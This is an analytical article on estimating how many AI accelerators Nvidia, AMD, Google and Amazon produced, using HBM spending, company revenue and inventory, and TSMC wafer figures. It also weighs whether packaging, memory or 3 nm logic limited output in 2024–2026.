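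Epoch AI repeated the calculation for eight quarters, using figures from whichever supplier had disclosed the most useful ones. For example, SK Hynix said HBM was about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth.

| HBM market, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 35.1 |

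The annual totals match Micron's estimates of about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, and Goldman Sachs's $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI checked its quarterly figures against these estimates while building them, so the match is partly by design. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than any single quarter. But dividing the totals evenly into quarters would be worse than using the quarterly figures, because it would hide events such as the fall in early 2025, after Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM ahead of US export controls.

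### From dollars to accelerators

Spending on HBM converts to accelerators as follows:

accelerators = HBM spending × packaging yield ÷ (price per GB × GB per accelerator)

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025. Its cost breakdown of the B200 prices HBM3E, the main type that year, at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. At $15, $24.3 billion buys 1.62 billion GB. A packaging yield of 95% leaves 1.54 billion GB in working packages, enough for 8.0 million B200s.

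The table repeats the calculation for three products and three prices. The lowest price is from S&P Global (2025), which reported an analyst estimate of $1.49 per unit for Micron's HBM. The unit is apparently a gigabit, which makes the price about $12 per gigabyte.

| If Nvidia had made only | $12 per GB | $15 per GB | $17 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 (141 GB) | 13.6 million | 10.9 million | 9.6 million |
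| B200 (192 GB) | 10.0 million | 8.0 million | 7.1 million |
| B300 (288 GB) | 6.7 million | 5.3 million | 4.7 million |

The choice of product changes the estimated number of accelerators by a factor of two, while the whole range of prices changes it by about 40%. A realistic mix of products gives a number between the single-product estimates. According to Epoch AI, B300s were 63% of the accelerators Nvidia sold in the fourth quarter of 2025. If the rest had been B200s and the mix had been the same all year, the average accelerator would have had 252 GB, and the $24.3 billion would have supplied 6.1 million accelerators. Lowering the B300's share by ten percentage points raises that number by about 4%.

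Epoch AI calculated the $24.3 billion from chip counts, as it did Nvidia's share of packaging capacity, so the figure can't be used to check those counts. Multiplying Micron's $35 billion figure for the HBM market by TrendForce's estimate that Nvidia used 68% of the world's HBM by value gives a more independent figure of $23.8 billion. Using it would lower every number in the table by 2%.

### Memory that was not in a sold accelerator

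All the results in the table are higher than the 4.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2025. At $15 per gigabyte and a 95% yield, $24.3 billion of HBM would have been enough for 342 GB in each of those accelerators. No Nvidia accelerator on sale that year had more than 288 GB. Even at $17 per gigabyte, the average would be 302 GB, so a large part of the memory must have gone elsewhere.

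Some of the HBM was in storage. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that 70 to 80% of this was for accelerators and that HBM made up 30 to 70% of that, which implies that Nvidia had between $0.8 billion and $2.1 billion of unused HBM. The middle of the range, $1.4 billion, is enough for about 300,000 B300s. The 700,000 unsold H200s contained roughly another $1.5 billion of HBM.

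Some of the memory was also in Blackwell accelerators that Nvidia had not yet finished or sold. Nvidia's stock of unfinished and finished products, including the H200s, stood at $17.6 billion in January 2026. Companies value such stock at what it cost to make, and memory is the largest part of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components in the last quarter of 2025.

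Google and Amazon are harder to check because the partners that manufacture their chips hold the stock, so it doesn't appear in Google's or Amazon's accounts. Epoch AI leaves this stock out, so its estimates of how much memory the two companies used in 2025 are probably too low.

Epoch AI assumes that two-thirds of the HBM in the accelerators sold in a quarter entered packaging in the previous quarter and one-third in the same quarter, to allow for the two months between packaging and sale. So a jump in HBM shipments mostly affects accelerator sales in the next quarter.

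Failed packages account for the remaining loss. Epoch AI's cost breakdown for the B200 allowed for packaging yields from 65% to 95%. With a yield of 65%, $24.3 billion of memory at $15 per gigabyte would supply 3.7 million B300s instead of 5.3 million. Yield matters much less for 2026 if TSMC's recent figures of 98% or more are right.

### How much memory each accelerator gets

Designers can change the amount of memory per accelerator after analysts have made their forecasts. Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's planned successor to Rubin, is an extreme case. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected it to have 1,024 GB. TrendForce expected 384 GB in June 2026, and Epoch AI later cited reports of configurations as low as 192 GB. A billion gigabytes of HBM would supply about 1 million accelerators with 1,024 GB each, 2.6 million with 384 GB, or 5.2 million with 192 GB.

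TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia had planned on twelve-layer stacks of HBM4E, the most advanced type, but began considering eight-layer stacks and ordinary HBM4 as well in the third quarter of 2026, because DRAM was scarce and suppliers might not get twelve-layer HBM4E ready on time. Using eight layers instead of twelve cuts the memory in each accelerator by a third, so the same number of DRAM dies can supply 50% more accelerators.

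Sources disagree about whether Nvidia wants the extra accelerators. The investment bank Cantor heard in conversations at a memory conference that Nvidia preferred eight layers so that it could keep its shipments at about 15 million GPUs (박, 2026, *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*). TrendForce thinks that Nvidia's main goal for Rubin Ultra is faster memory connections and that volume comes second. Either way, a forecast that converts 2027 memory supply using the original specification will underestimate the number of accelerators.

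TrendForce expects custom accelerators, such as Google's and Amazon's, to go from 96 or 192 GB of memory each to 216 or 288 GB in 2026. An analyst who kept using the older specifications would overestimate how many of these chips a given amount of memory could supply.

### HBM prices in 2026 and 2027

HBM4, which Nvidia uses in Rubin, went into volume production in 2026. Micron began shipping it for Rubin systems in March (S&P Global, 2026). SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in both shipments and revenue by the fourth quarter (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). The average price per gigabyte therefore rose during the year even where contracts fixed the price of each product.

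Suppliers keep contract prices secret, and the reported ones vary widely. TweakTown's *SK hynix 'drastically' raises next-gen HBM4 supply price* relays a Korean report on SK Hynix's prices. Samsung's HBM4 price is from The Asia Business Daily's *"Samsung Is More Expensive"...Nvidia Activates Two-Track HBM4 Strategy*. The averages across all generations are TrendForce's, as reported by 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. The last column gives every price per gigabyte, assuming a twelve-layer stack holds 36 GB.

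| Product | Reported price | Per GB |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix twelve-layer HBM3E | $300s per stack | $8–11 |
| SK Hynix twelve-layer HBM4 | $500s per stack | $14–17 |
| Samsung HBM4, February 2026 | about $700 per stack | $19 |
| All HBM, 2026 average | $1.74 per Gb | $14 |
| All HBM, 2027 average | $3.84 per Gb | $31 |
| HBM4, 2027 | $3–5 per Gb | $24–40 |

Other reports from August 2026 seem to contradict the 2026 average of $14 per gigabyte. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix’s HBM4 Push Puts HBM, General Memory Pricing* (2026) cites the broker Fubon's estimate of $17 to $18 per gigabyte for HBM3E and $31 to $32 for Nvidia's HBM4, both above that average. The most likely explanation is that Fubon's prices are for 2027 contracts, which buyers and suppliers were negotiating at the time. They are close to TrendForce's 2027 forecasts.

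Published forecasts rarely give HBM volume in gigabytes, but Epoch AI's figures imply a total for 2026. Its estimate of 5.9 million Nvidia accelerators, nearly all with about 288 GB, comes to 1.7 billion GB, or 1.8 billion with packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM that year, so the world total would be about 3.4 billion GB, worth $48 billion at $14 per gigabyte. The 2025 market was $35 billion at $15 per gigabyte, or about 2.3 billion GB, so volume would grow by nearly half from 2025 to 2026.

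For 2027, TrendForce expects HBM volume to grow by another 50 to 60% and the average price to rise by 121%, which would more than triple revenue to around $160 billion. An analyst who treated this revenue growth as growth in memory volume would overestimate the 2027 supply by a factor of 2.2. Micron has also raised its revenue forecast for the HBM market. In December 2025 it expected the market to reach $100 billion in 2028, but by mid-2026 it expected the market to pass that level in 2027, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*.

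### What the memory shortage does to dollar-based estimates

Ordinary DRAM prices rose before HBM prices did, so HBM revenue can no longer be estimated as a fixed share of DRAM revenue. TrendForce (2026) forecast in May that the DRAM market would reach $618.7 billion in 2026, 303% more than in 2025. Applying HBM's 2025 share of about 23% to that forecast would give $141 billion of HBM revenue, roughly three times the $48 billion implied by volume. HBM's 40% share of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in 2025 can't be applied to 2026 for the same reason, so an estimate for 2026 needs a newly disclosed share.

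HBM prices rose much more slowly than ordinary DRAM prices because suppliers set them in annual contracts. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and the early HBM3E prices were well below those of 2025. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reported that suppliers renegotiated these prices once the shortage began, but forecast only a slight increase for 2026. In January 2026, analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM to more than double that year, according to S&P Global (2026).

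HBM prices should catch up mostly at the start of 2027. SK Hynix said in October 2026 that it had agreed on the next year's prices and volumes with its main customers. Forecasts of the price increase rose during negotiations. In August, TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cited analysts who expected more than 50% and the bank UBS, which expected 79%. In October, TrendForce forecast 121%. At the new average of $31 per gigabyte, $24.3 billion would buy enough memory for 2.6 million accelerators with 288 GB each, half as many as at $15. HBM revenue could therefore jump in the first quarter of 2027 without any increase in the number of stacks.

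Prices also depend on the customer. Cantor heard that SK Hynix charges Nvidia $32 per gigabyte of HBM4, Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, $36, and AMD $40. If so, AMD gets 20% less memory per dollar than Nvidia, and using a single average price would overstate the number of AMD accelerators and understate the number of Nvidia accelerators.

The shortage also affects wafer-based estimates, even though they avoid the problem of prices. According to TrendForce, a wafer of ordinary server memory has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects memory makers to divide their wafers between the two based on the HBM prices they can negotiate, so a forecast of HBM wafers also depends on those prices.

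## How are finished chips counted from company accounts?

Counting backward from revenue takes more than one division, because a designer usually sells several accelerators at different prices. The analyst has to split the revenue among them first:

chips sold = sum over products of (accelerator revenue × product's share of revenue ÷ product's average price)

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Sales dataset describes how it applies this method to each company. Only Nvidia reports something close to the first term, so the method involves more guesswork for AMD and Google and does not work at all for Amazon. The dataset aims to count all delivered chips, including those not yet switched on.

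### One quarter of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's revenue was $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended on October 26, 2025. According to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results*, $51.2 billion of that came from data centers, with $43.0 billion from computing and $8.2 billion from networking. A chip count should use only the computing revenue, because dividing all data-center revenue by chip prices would give 19% too many chips.

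Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of computing revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. At 97%, hardware revenue was $41.7 billion. According to Epoch AI, the B300 had reached about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue. Nvidia said that sales of the H20, a weakened chip for China, were insignificant. The split below follows from Epoch AI's published counts for that October.

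| | H100 and H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 5% | 30% | 65% |
| Revenue | $2.1 billion | $12.5 billion | $27.1 billion |
| Average price | $25,600 | $37,000 | $43,000 |
| Chips sold | 82,000 | 338,000 | 631,000 |

The total is 1.05 million accelerators. It would be 1.19 million if every price were at the low end of Epoch AI's range, and 0.92 million if every price were at the high end.

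Nvidia doesn't publish these prices, and the evidence for them is mixed. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Most B200s are sold in racks of 72, which analysts price at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. But a rack also contains networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and parts that other companies may supply. A production cost of about $6,400 and a gross margin of 75 to 80% imply a price of only $25,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI settled on $33,000 to $42,000, after widening a narrower range in a way it calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300 it adds 10 to 20%, mostly for the extra memory.

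Nvidia's disclosures influenced the Hopper prices in Epoch AI's model. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made the model use higher prices than intended. The fix pushed the number of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same total as before. The match with Huang's four million Hoppers is therefore partly by design. For Blackwell, the model gives 2.54 million through October 2025, about 15% below the three million packages that Huang's figure implies. Slightly high prices or a wrong split between the generations could explain that gap.

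### Why one average price misleads

Nvidia's computing revenue was 56% higher in the October 2025 quarter than a year earlier, but the number of chips it sold did not grow with it. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists sales of 1.07 million Nvidia accelerators for July to September 2024 and 1.03 million for the same months of 2025. In 2024 Nvidia was selling H100s and H200s at about $28,000 and H20s at about $12,000. A year later, nearly all the chips it sold were from the more expensive Blackwell generation.

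An analyst who used the 2024 average of about $24,000 for 2025 would have counted 1.65 million chips, almost 60% too many. The analyst would also have missed the main change, that roughly the same number of packages supplied nearly three times as much computing power.

The mix of chips is still changing. In April 2026 TrendForce cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's 2026 high-end shipments from 29% to 22%, and Hopper's from 10% to 7%. If a Rubin sells for more than a Blackwell, a smaller share for Rubin means more chips for the same revenue. TrendForce's figures are shares of units, so an analyst has to convert them before applying them to revenue. In the quarter above, for example, Hoppers were 8% of the chips but 5% of the revenue.

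### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators together with revenue from its server processors, so Instinct revenue is itself an estimate. AMD said Instinct brought in over $5 billion in 2024, including over $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters from product launches and remarks on earnings calls. For the third quarter of 2025, it attributes 40 to 53% of AMD's $4.34 billion in data-center revenue to Instinct.

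The price range is even wider for AMD because it was selling two generations at once. Revenue of $2 billion would mean 160,000 of the older MI300X at $12,500 each, or 73,000 of the newer MI355X at $27,500 each. Using Epoch AI's mix of chips, the total is about 114,000.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. The count therefore starts from Broadcom's accounts:

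1. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year.
2. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, was for custom accelerators and the rest for networking.
3. Google accounted for roughly 90% of the $13 billion, or about $12 billion.

No list price exists for a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs Broadcom to make and adds Broadcom's margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

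The seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom about $5,000. At a 50% Broadcom margin, Google would pay $10,000 per chip, so a billion dollars would buy 100,000 of them. At 65%, the price would be about $14,300 and the same money would buy about 70,000. Epoch AI uses a margin of around 60%. The bank UBS estimated 55%, while Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50%.

The split between TPU versions matters even more, since a seventh-generation TPU costs Google about three times as much as a v6e. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about margins and about how quickly Google switches from one version to the next. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power by 36%.

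Amazon mostly rents out its Trainium chips or uses them itself, so they can't be counted from sales revenue. Epoch AI relies instead on Amazon's statement about its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and spreads them over 2024 and 2025 using analysts' estimates of how production grew.

Before Amazon made that statement, Epoch AI had used data centers to estimate the total number of Trainium2 chips. It estimated that about a million were running at two large sites Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic, then scaled up to include chips elsewhere. This gave a total of 2.5 million, about 1.8 times Amazon's later figure. If the estimate for the two sites was right, they held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, a much larger share than Epoch AI had assumed when scaling up.

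### When the parts were used

A count of sales has to be moved back in time before an analyst can compare it with supplies of parts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components dataset sets out the rule:

parts used in a quarter = (1 − w) × chips sold that quarter + w × chips sold the next quarter

Here w is the share of a quarter's chips whose parts were used in the previous quarter. If sales are even across the quarter's 13 weeks and TSMC finishes each logic wafer ten weeks before the sale, then chips sold in the first ten weeks contain logic from the previous quarter, so w is 10/13, or 77%. An eight-week lead for memory and packaging would give 8/13, or 62%, which Epoch AI rounds to two-thirds.

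The two stages also need different starting points. TSMC records revenue when it ships a finished wafer, so Epoch AI counts logic when the wafer is finished. Packaging capacity measures how much work the lines can hold, so Epoch AI counts a package and its memory when the package enters the line.

The shift has no effect when sales are steady. If sales grow by a fraction g from one quarter to the next, the parts used exceed the current quarter's sales by a fraction w × g. NVIDIA (2026) reported that data-center revenue rose 22% in the quarter to January 2026. If the number of chips rose as fast, production in the October quarter used 15% more packaging and 17% more logic than went into the chips sold that quarter.

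The effect can be much larger for a single product. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 215,000 B300s in the second quarter of 2025 and 541,000 in the third. The rule implies that TSMC started packaging 433,000 in the second quarter, twice as many as Nvidia sold. When a product is being phased out, packaging starts fall below sales. Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s in the fourth quarter of 2024 but only 329,000 in the next quarter, so packaging starts in the fourth quarter were about 446,000, a third below sales.

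Differences between financial and calendar quarters add a smaller error. Nvidia's October quarter, for example, ran four weeks into the fourth calendar quarter. Epoch AI splits sales from such periods between calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales, which counts some chips too early when sales are rising.

The rule also requires figures for sales that may not have happened yet. To estimate the parts used at the end of 2025, Epoch AI needed sales for early 2026. For Amazon, it extended the previous year's growth of about 17% a quarter and estimated 390,000 Trainium chips. For Google, it took Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue, subtracted 40% for networking, and assigned 85% of the rest to TPUs. This gave an estimate of 441,000 TPUs, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000.

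### Chips made but not sold

For Nvidia, Epoch AI used the company's inventory instead. Production and sales differ by whatever goes into or out of stock:

chips made = chips sold + increase in unsold chips + chips written off

Nvidia's inventory grew from $15.0 billion in July 2025 to $19.8 billion in October. It was $21.4 billion on January 25, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Sales alone would therefore understate how many chips Nvidia was making in those months.

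The accounts value stock at cost, so a B300 that sells for $43,000 might appear in them at less than $8,000. That estimate adds 96 GB of memory, at $15 per gigabyte, to the B200's production cost of $6,400. Dividing the $8.8 billion of finished goods by a cost of $7,500, roughly right for a mix of B300s and B200s, gives about 1.2 million chips, whereas dividing by the B300's selling price would give only about 200,000.

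The table assigns 75% of the stock to accelerators, the middle of Epoch AI's range, which comes from their share of Nvidia's revenue.

| Stock in January 2026 | Balance | Accelerators' share | Rough contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | $2.9 billion | memory for about 300,000 B300s, and other parts |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | about 880,000 Blackwells, at full cost |
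| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | $6.6 billion | 700,000 H200s and about 550,000 Blackwells |

An accelerator counts as work in process, or unfinished, once Nvidia receives its logic dies. It then spends far longer in packaging and assembly than in the testing and cutting that come first. Epoch AI infers from this that about 70% of the unfinished chips (range 55 to 82%) had already used memory and packaging. The others had used only logic and had cost Nvidia little so far, so the number of unfinished chips was probably higher than the 880,000 in the table.

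The cost per chip could also be too low. Nvidia's cost of revenue in the October 2025 quarter was $15.2 billion. If computing products accounted for the same share of costs as of revenue, they cost $11.4 billion, or about $11,000 per accelerator. The chips' estimated production costs average only about $7,000, but Nvidia also pays for the processors, boards and other equipment it sells with its accelerators, and some of that equipment is presumably in its inventory too. At $11,000 each, the table's count of Blackwells would fall from 1.4 million to about a million.

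Epoch AI assumes that most of this stock would sell within about a quarter. That doesn't show which stock figure is right, because Nvidia was selling fast enough in early 2026 to sell either amount in that time. The date of the accounts is also a small problem, because some chips in stock on January 25 used parts from January 2026 rather than from 2025.

By April 2026 Nvidia's inventory had reached $25.8 billion, and raw materials had risen by 75% to $6.6 billion. The dollar balance doesn't show whether Nvidia held more memory, had paid more for it, or was collecting parts for Vera Rubin, which the company described as in full production in its results for the July quarter.

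Epoch AI treats AMD's inventory differently, adding only the finished goods and the memory in raw materials. AMD had already reported its sales for the first quarter of 2026 when Epoch AI made its estimate, and those sales included many of the chips that had been unfinished in December. Adding the unfinished inventory would have counted those chips twice. The finished goods were worth $2.5 billion in March 2026, but 15% to 70% of that may have been Instinct accelerators, so the adjustment could be anywhere from $0.4 billion to $1.8 billion.

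### The H20 write-down and the unsold H200s

In April 2025 the US government began to require a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia was left with chips it could not sell and wrote down their value. These chips had used logic, memory and packaging but never appeared in revenue. Epoch AI divides an inventory write-down of $1.9 billion by the H20's production cost and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches other reports of the number left unsold.

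Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and for commitments to buy supplies it no longer needed (NVIDIA, 2025). Dividing the whole charge by the cost of an H20 would give about 1.5 million chips, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate.

The 10-Q provides a check on Epoch AI's $1.9 billion figure. Across all its products, Nvidia recorded $2.3 billion for inventory and $3.0 billion for purchase obligations that quarter. Inventory therefore made up at most $2.3 billion of the $4.5 billion H20 charge, and at least $1.5 billion, because obligations made up no more than $3.0 billion. Epoch AI's figure is in the middle of that range. At its implied cost of about $2,900 per chip, the range is equivalent to 510,000 to 790,000 chips.

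Nvidia also said on its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, or around 220,000 chips at about $11,400 each. This figure is a poor guide to the total because it covers only the orders Nvidia would have filled in the two and a half weeks between the new rule and the end of the quarter.

A company can still sell chips it has written down, and an analyst may then count them twice. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X accelerators, also made for China, and reversed $360 million of the write-down in late 2025 when it received licenses and sold some of them. Epoch AI counts the whole batch as produced when AMD made it and excludes the later sales from its count of parts used.

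Nvidia's accounts contain no similar sign of the H200s it held at the end of 2025. The evidence is a Reuters report, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), that Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million for 2026. About 100,000 of those in stock were GH200s, which combine a Hopper accelerator with a CPU. Epoch AI values all 700,000 at $3,480 each, or about $2.4 billion in total, and subtracts this from the value of Nvidia's finished goods before converting the rest into a number of Blackwells.

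An analyst who counted only sales would have missed about half of the H100s and H200s produced in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 684,000 of these chips in the first three quarters, fewer than it had in stock at the end of the year.

Epoch AI is mostly guessing when Nvidia made the unsold H200s. It assigns 45% of them, or 315,000, to the third quarter, and estimates that Nvidia sold only 127,000 H100s and H200s in that quarter. Nvidia would then have made more than twice as many of these chips for inventory as it sold. This is possible if Nvidia expected to be allowed to sell them in China, but dividing them differently between quarters would shift a lot of the estimated memory and packaging use from one quarter to another.

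### Logic wafers from TSMC's revenue

Dividing revenue by price also gives an estimate of how many logic wafers TSMC makes. Every quarter, TSMC publishes each manufacturing process's share of its wafer revenue. Its 3 nm process brought in $8.01 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 28% of the total. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000.

| 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Wafers at $20,000 | SemiAnalysis's count | Price that SemiAnalysis's count implies |
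|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | $22,700 |
| Q2 | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | $21,200 |
| Q3 | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | $22,100 |
| Q4 | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | $20,800 |

The counts differ by 4 to 13%, and Epoch AI's is higher every time, most likely because it assumes a fixed price per wafer. TSMC sells several versions of the 3 nm process, and the price also depends on the customer, the volume and the contract. If customers move to a more expensive version, revenue rises without any additional wafers. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that the average price fell by 8% between the first quarter and the last. If so, 3 nm output grew by 79%, whereas assuming a fixed price gives only 64%, the same as revenue growth.

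Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 per wafer gives a fourth-quarter total of 364,000 to 471,000 wafers, so the agreement with SemiAnalysis is closer than the method could guarantee.

The 5 nm figures have a similar problem because TSMC includes its 4 nm wafers in them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use 4 nm, which Epoch AI prices at $18,500 a wafer, compared with $17,500 for 5 nm. The fourth quarter's $10.08 billion is equivalent to 576,000 wafers at the lower price or 545,000 at the higher one.

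Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced capacity at 90%, with a range of 85 to 95%, and divides TSMC's wafer count by that share to estimate the worldwide total. For 3 nm in the fourth quarter, this raises the count from 400,000 wafers to about 445,000.

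## Which part has limited world output?

Packaging was the scarcest part of an AI accelerator until early 2025, and memory was scarcest later that year. By late 2026 designers were short of packaging, memory and TSMC's 3 nm logic wafers. Most of the evidence for 2024 and 2025 comes from Epoch AI, which estimated how much of each input Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used each quarter.

### Who used the parts

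| Share of supply | Nvidia, 2024 | Nvidia, 2025 | Google, AMD and Amazon, 2025 | All four, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 53.4% | 58.5% | 28% | 87% |
| HBM, by value | 45.6% | 69.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Logic wafers, 3–5 nm | 5.4% | 7.4% | 3% | 10% |

Google used about 13% of CoWoS capacity and 8% of HBM in 2025. AMD used 9% and 7%, and Amazon about 7% and 6%. TrendForce's HBM shares for the four companies add up to 95%, mostly because it gives AMD 10% rather than 7%.

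Nvidia's share of HBM rose by 24 percentage points in a year, while its share of packaging rose by only five. Its HBM use nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the world market doubled. The main reason for Nvidia's larger share of HBM is the B300's larger memory. Starting in December 2024, US export restrictions also cut Chinese purchases, which left more HBM for American designers.

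An earlier Epoch AI analysis gives slightly different totals for 2025, with the four companies using over 90% of CoWoS and HBM and about 12% of logic. It assumed that TSMC makes logic 16 weeks before an accelerator is sold, not ten, so it compared the year's chips with an earlier, smaller output of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, against 3.8 million in the newer model. Both versions imply that the four companies used 380,000 to 400,000 logic wafers, so they differ mainly in their supply figures.

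### From packaging to memory

The percentages in the table below are from Epoch AI, except the HBM figure for the second quarter of 2025, which is implied by Epoch AI's annual total. The wafer and dollar figures are the percentages multiplied by estimated supply.

| Quarter | CoWoS wafers used | Share of CoWoS capacity | HBM used | Share of HBM market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 102,000 | 98% | $4.9 billion | 64% |
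| Q1 2025 | 123,000 | 99% | $5.6 billion | 85% |
| Q2 2025 | 124,000 | 83% | $6.3 billion | about 80% |
| Q3 2025 | 149,000 | 86% | $8.7 billion | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 166,000 | 84% | $10.9 billion | 97% |

The four companies used almost the same amount of packaging in the second quarter of 2025 as in the first. Their share fell because TSMC had added capacity for about 24,000 more wafers. From the first quarter to the fourth, their packaging use grew by about 35%, while their HBM use almost doubled.

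The amount of memory on each packaging wafer helps explain this. It depends on the size of each package and how much memory each package holds.

| Product | Packages per wafer | Memory per package | Memory per packaging wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 25 | 80 GB | 2,000 GB |
| H200 | 25 | 141 GB | 3,525 GB |
| B200 | 14 | 192 GB | 2,688 GB |
| B300 | 14 | 288 GB | 4,032 GB |

When Nvidia moved from the H200 to the B200, each accelerator needed much more packaging but only a third more memory, so the accelerators made from one packaging wafer used 24% less memory. The B300 is the same size as the B200 but has 50% more memory. Early Blackwell production therefore strained packaging supply the most, and the switch to the B300 in the second half of 2025 made memory supply the most strained.

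### Testing for a binding input

Epoch AI concludes from these shares that packaging and memory, not logic, were the main limits on production in 2025. The shares alone can't establish that, partly because they measure different things. The packaging figure is a share of capacity, so 99% means that the lines were nearly full. The HBM figure is a share of the memory makers' sales, so the 97% at the end of 2025 means that other buyers got only 3% of the HBM sold. It doesn't show whether the memory factories were running at full capacity.

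A low share doesn't prove that there was spare supply either. The four companies used about two-thirds of the HBM sold in 2024, but other companies, including Chinese firms that were stockpiling it, bought the rest. The figure of 84% for packaging capacity used in late 2025 leaves out designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft. It also doesn't show the continuing shortage of CoWoS-L, the version that Blackwell needs.

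The quarterly figures are also less certain than the annual ones. Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times with randomly varied assumptions. In a meaningful share of runs, the four companies use more packaging in the first quarter of 2025 than TSMC had, which is impossible. For the full year, according to Epoch AI, use exceeds supply in almost no runs for packaging and in about 5% for HBM.

Stocks of parts provide a separate test, because when one input is short, the others pile up, as H100 wafers did in TSMC's die bank in 2023. By this test, HBM did not clearly limit Nvidia's output at the end of 2025, because Nvidia probably had about $1.4 billion of it in storage. Epoch AI counts stored HBM as used and assigns 70% of it, or about $1 billion, to the fourth quarter. Without that amount, the four companies' share of the quarter's HBM would be about 88%. But buyers also build up stocks when they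 expect a shortage. Nvidia said it was ordering early to secure parts with long lead times, and SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. On balance, memory was probably the tightest input by then, though not by as much as the 97% figure suggests.

The case that logic had room to grow is weaker, because AI's share of logic wafers would be low whether the other lines were idle or full of phone chips. TSMC did have idle lines in 2023, when use of its 5 nm process had fallen below 70%, according to SemiAnalysis. By October 2025, TSMC was describing both its logic and its packaging capacity for AI as very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's earnings call. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers together, so a large increase in 3 nm AI chips would have had to displace some phone production.

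AI's share of logic may also be higher than 10%. According to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of TSMC's $122 billion of revenue in 2025, or roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. In Epoch AI's model, the four companies spent only $15.3 billion on logic and packaging. TSMC's figure may include other designers' chips. If the whole difference were spent on advanced logic, AI's share of those wafers would be close to 20%.

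### The 3 nm shortage of 2026

Most accelerators sold in 2025 used 4 nm or 5 nm logic. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use TSMC's 3 nm process, which phone makers were already using. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, including wafers for the processors and networking chips that go with accelerators. They considered 3 nm wafers the main limit on production, with packaging "tight but easing" and memory the next constraint.

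They also estimated that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers phone makers were due to get from the year's 3 nm supply would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Designers would also have to find the memory and packaging for these chips.

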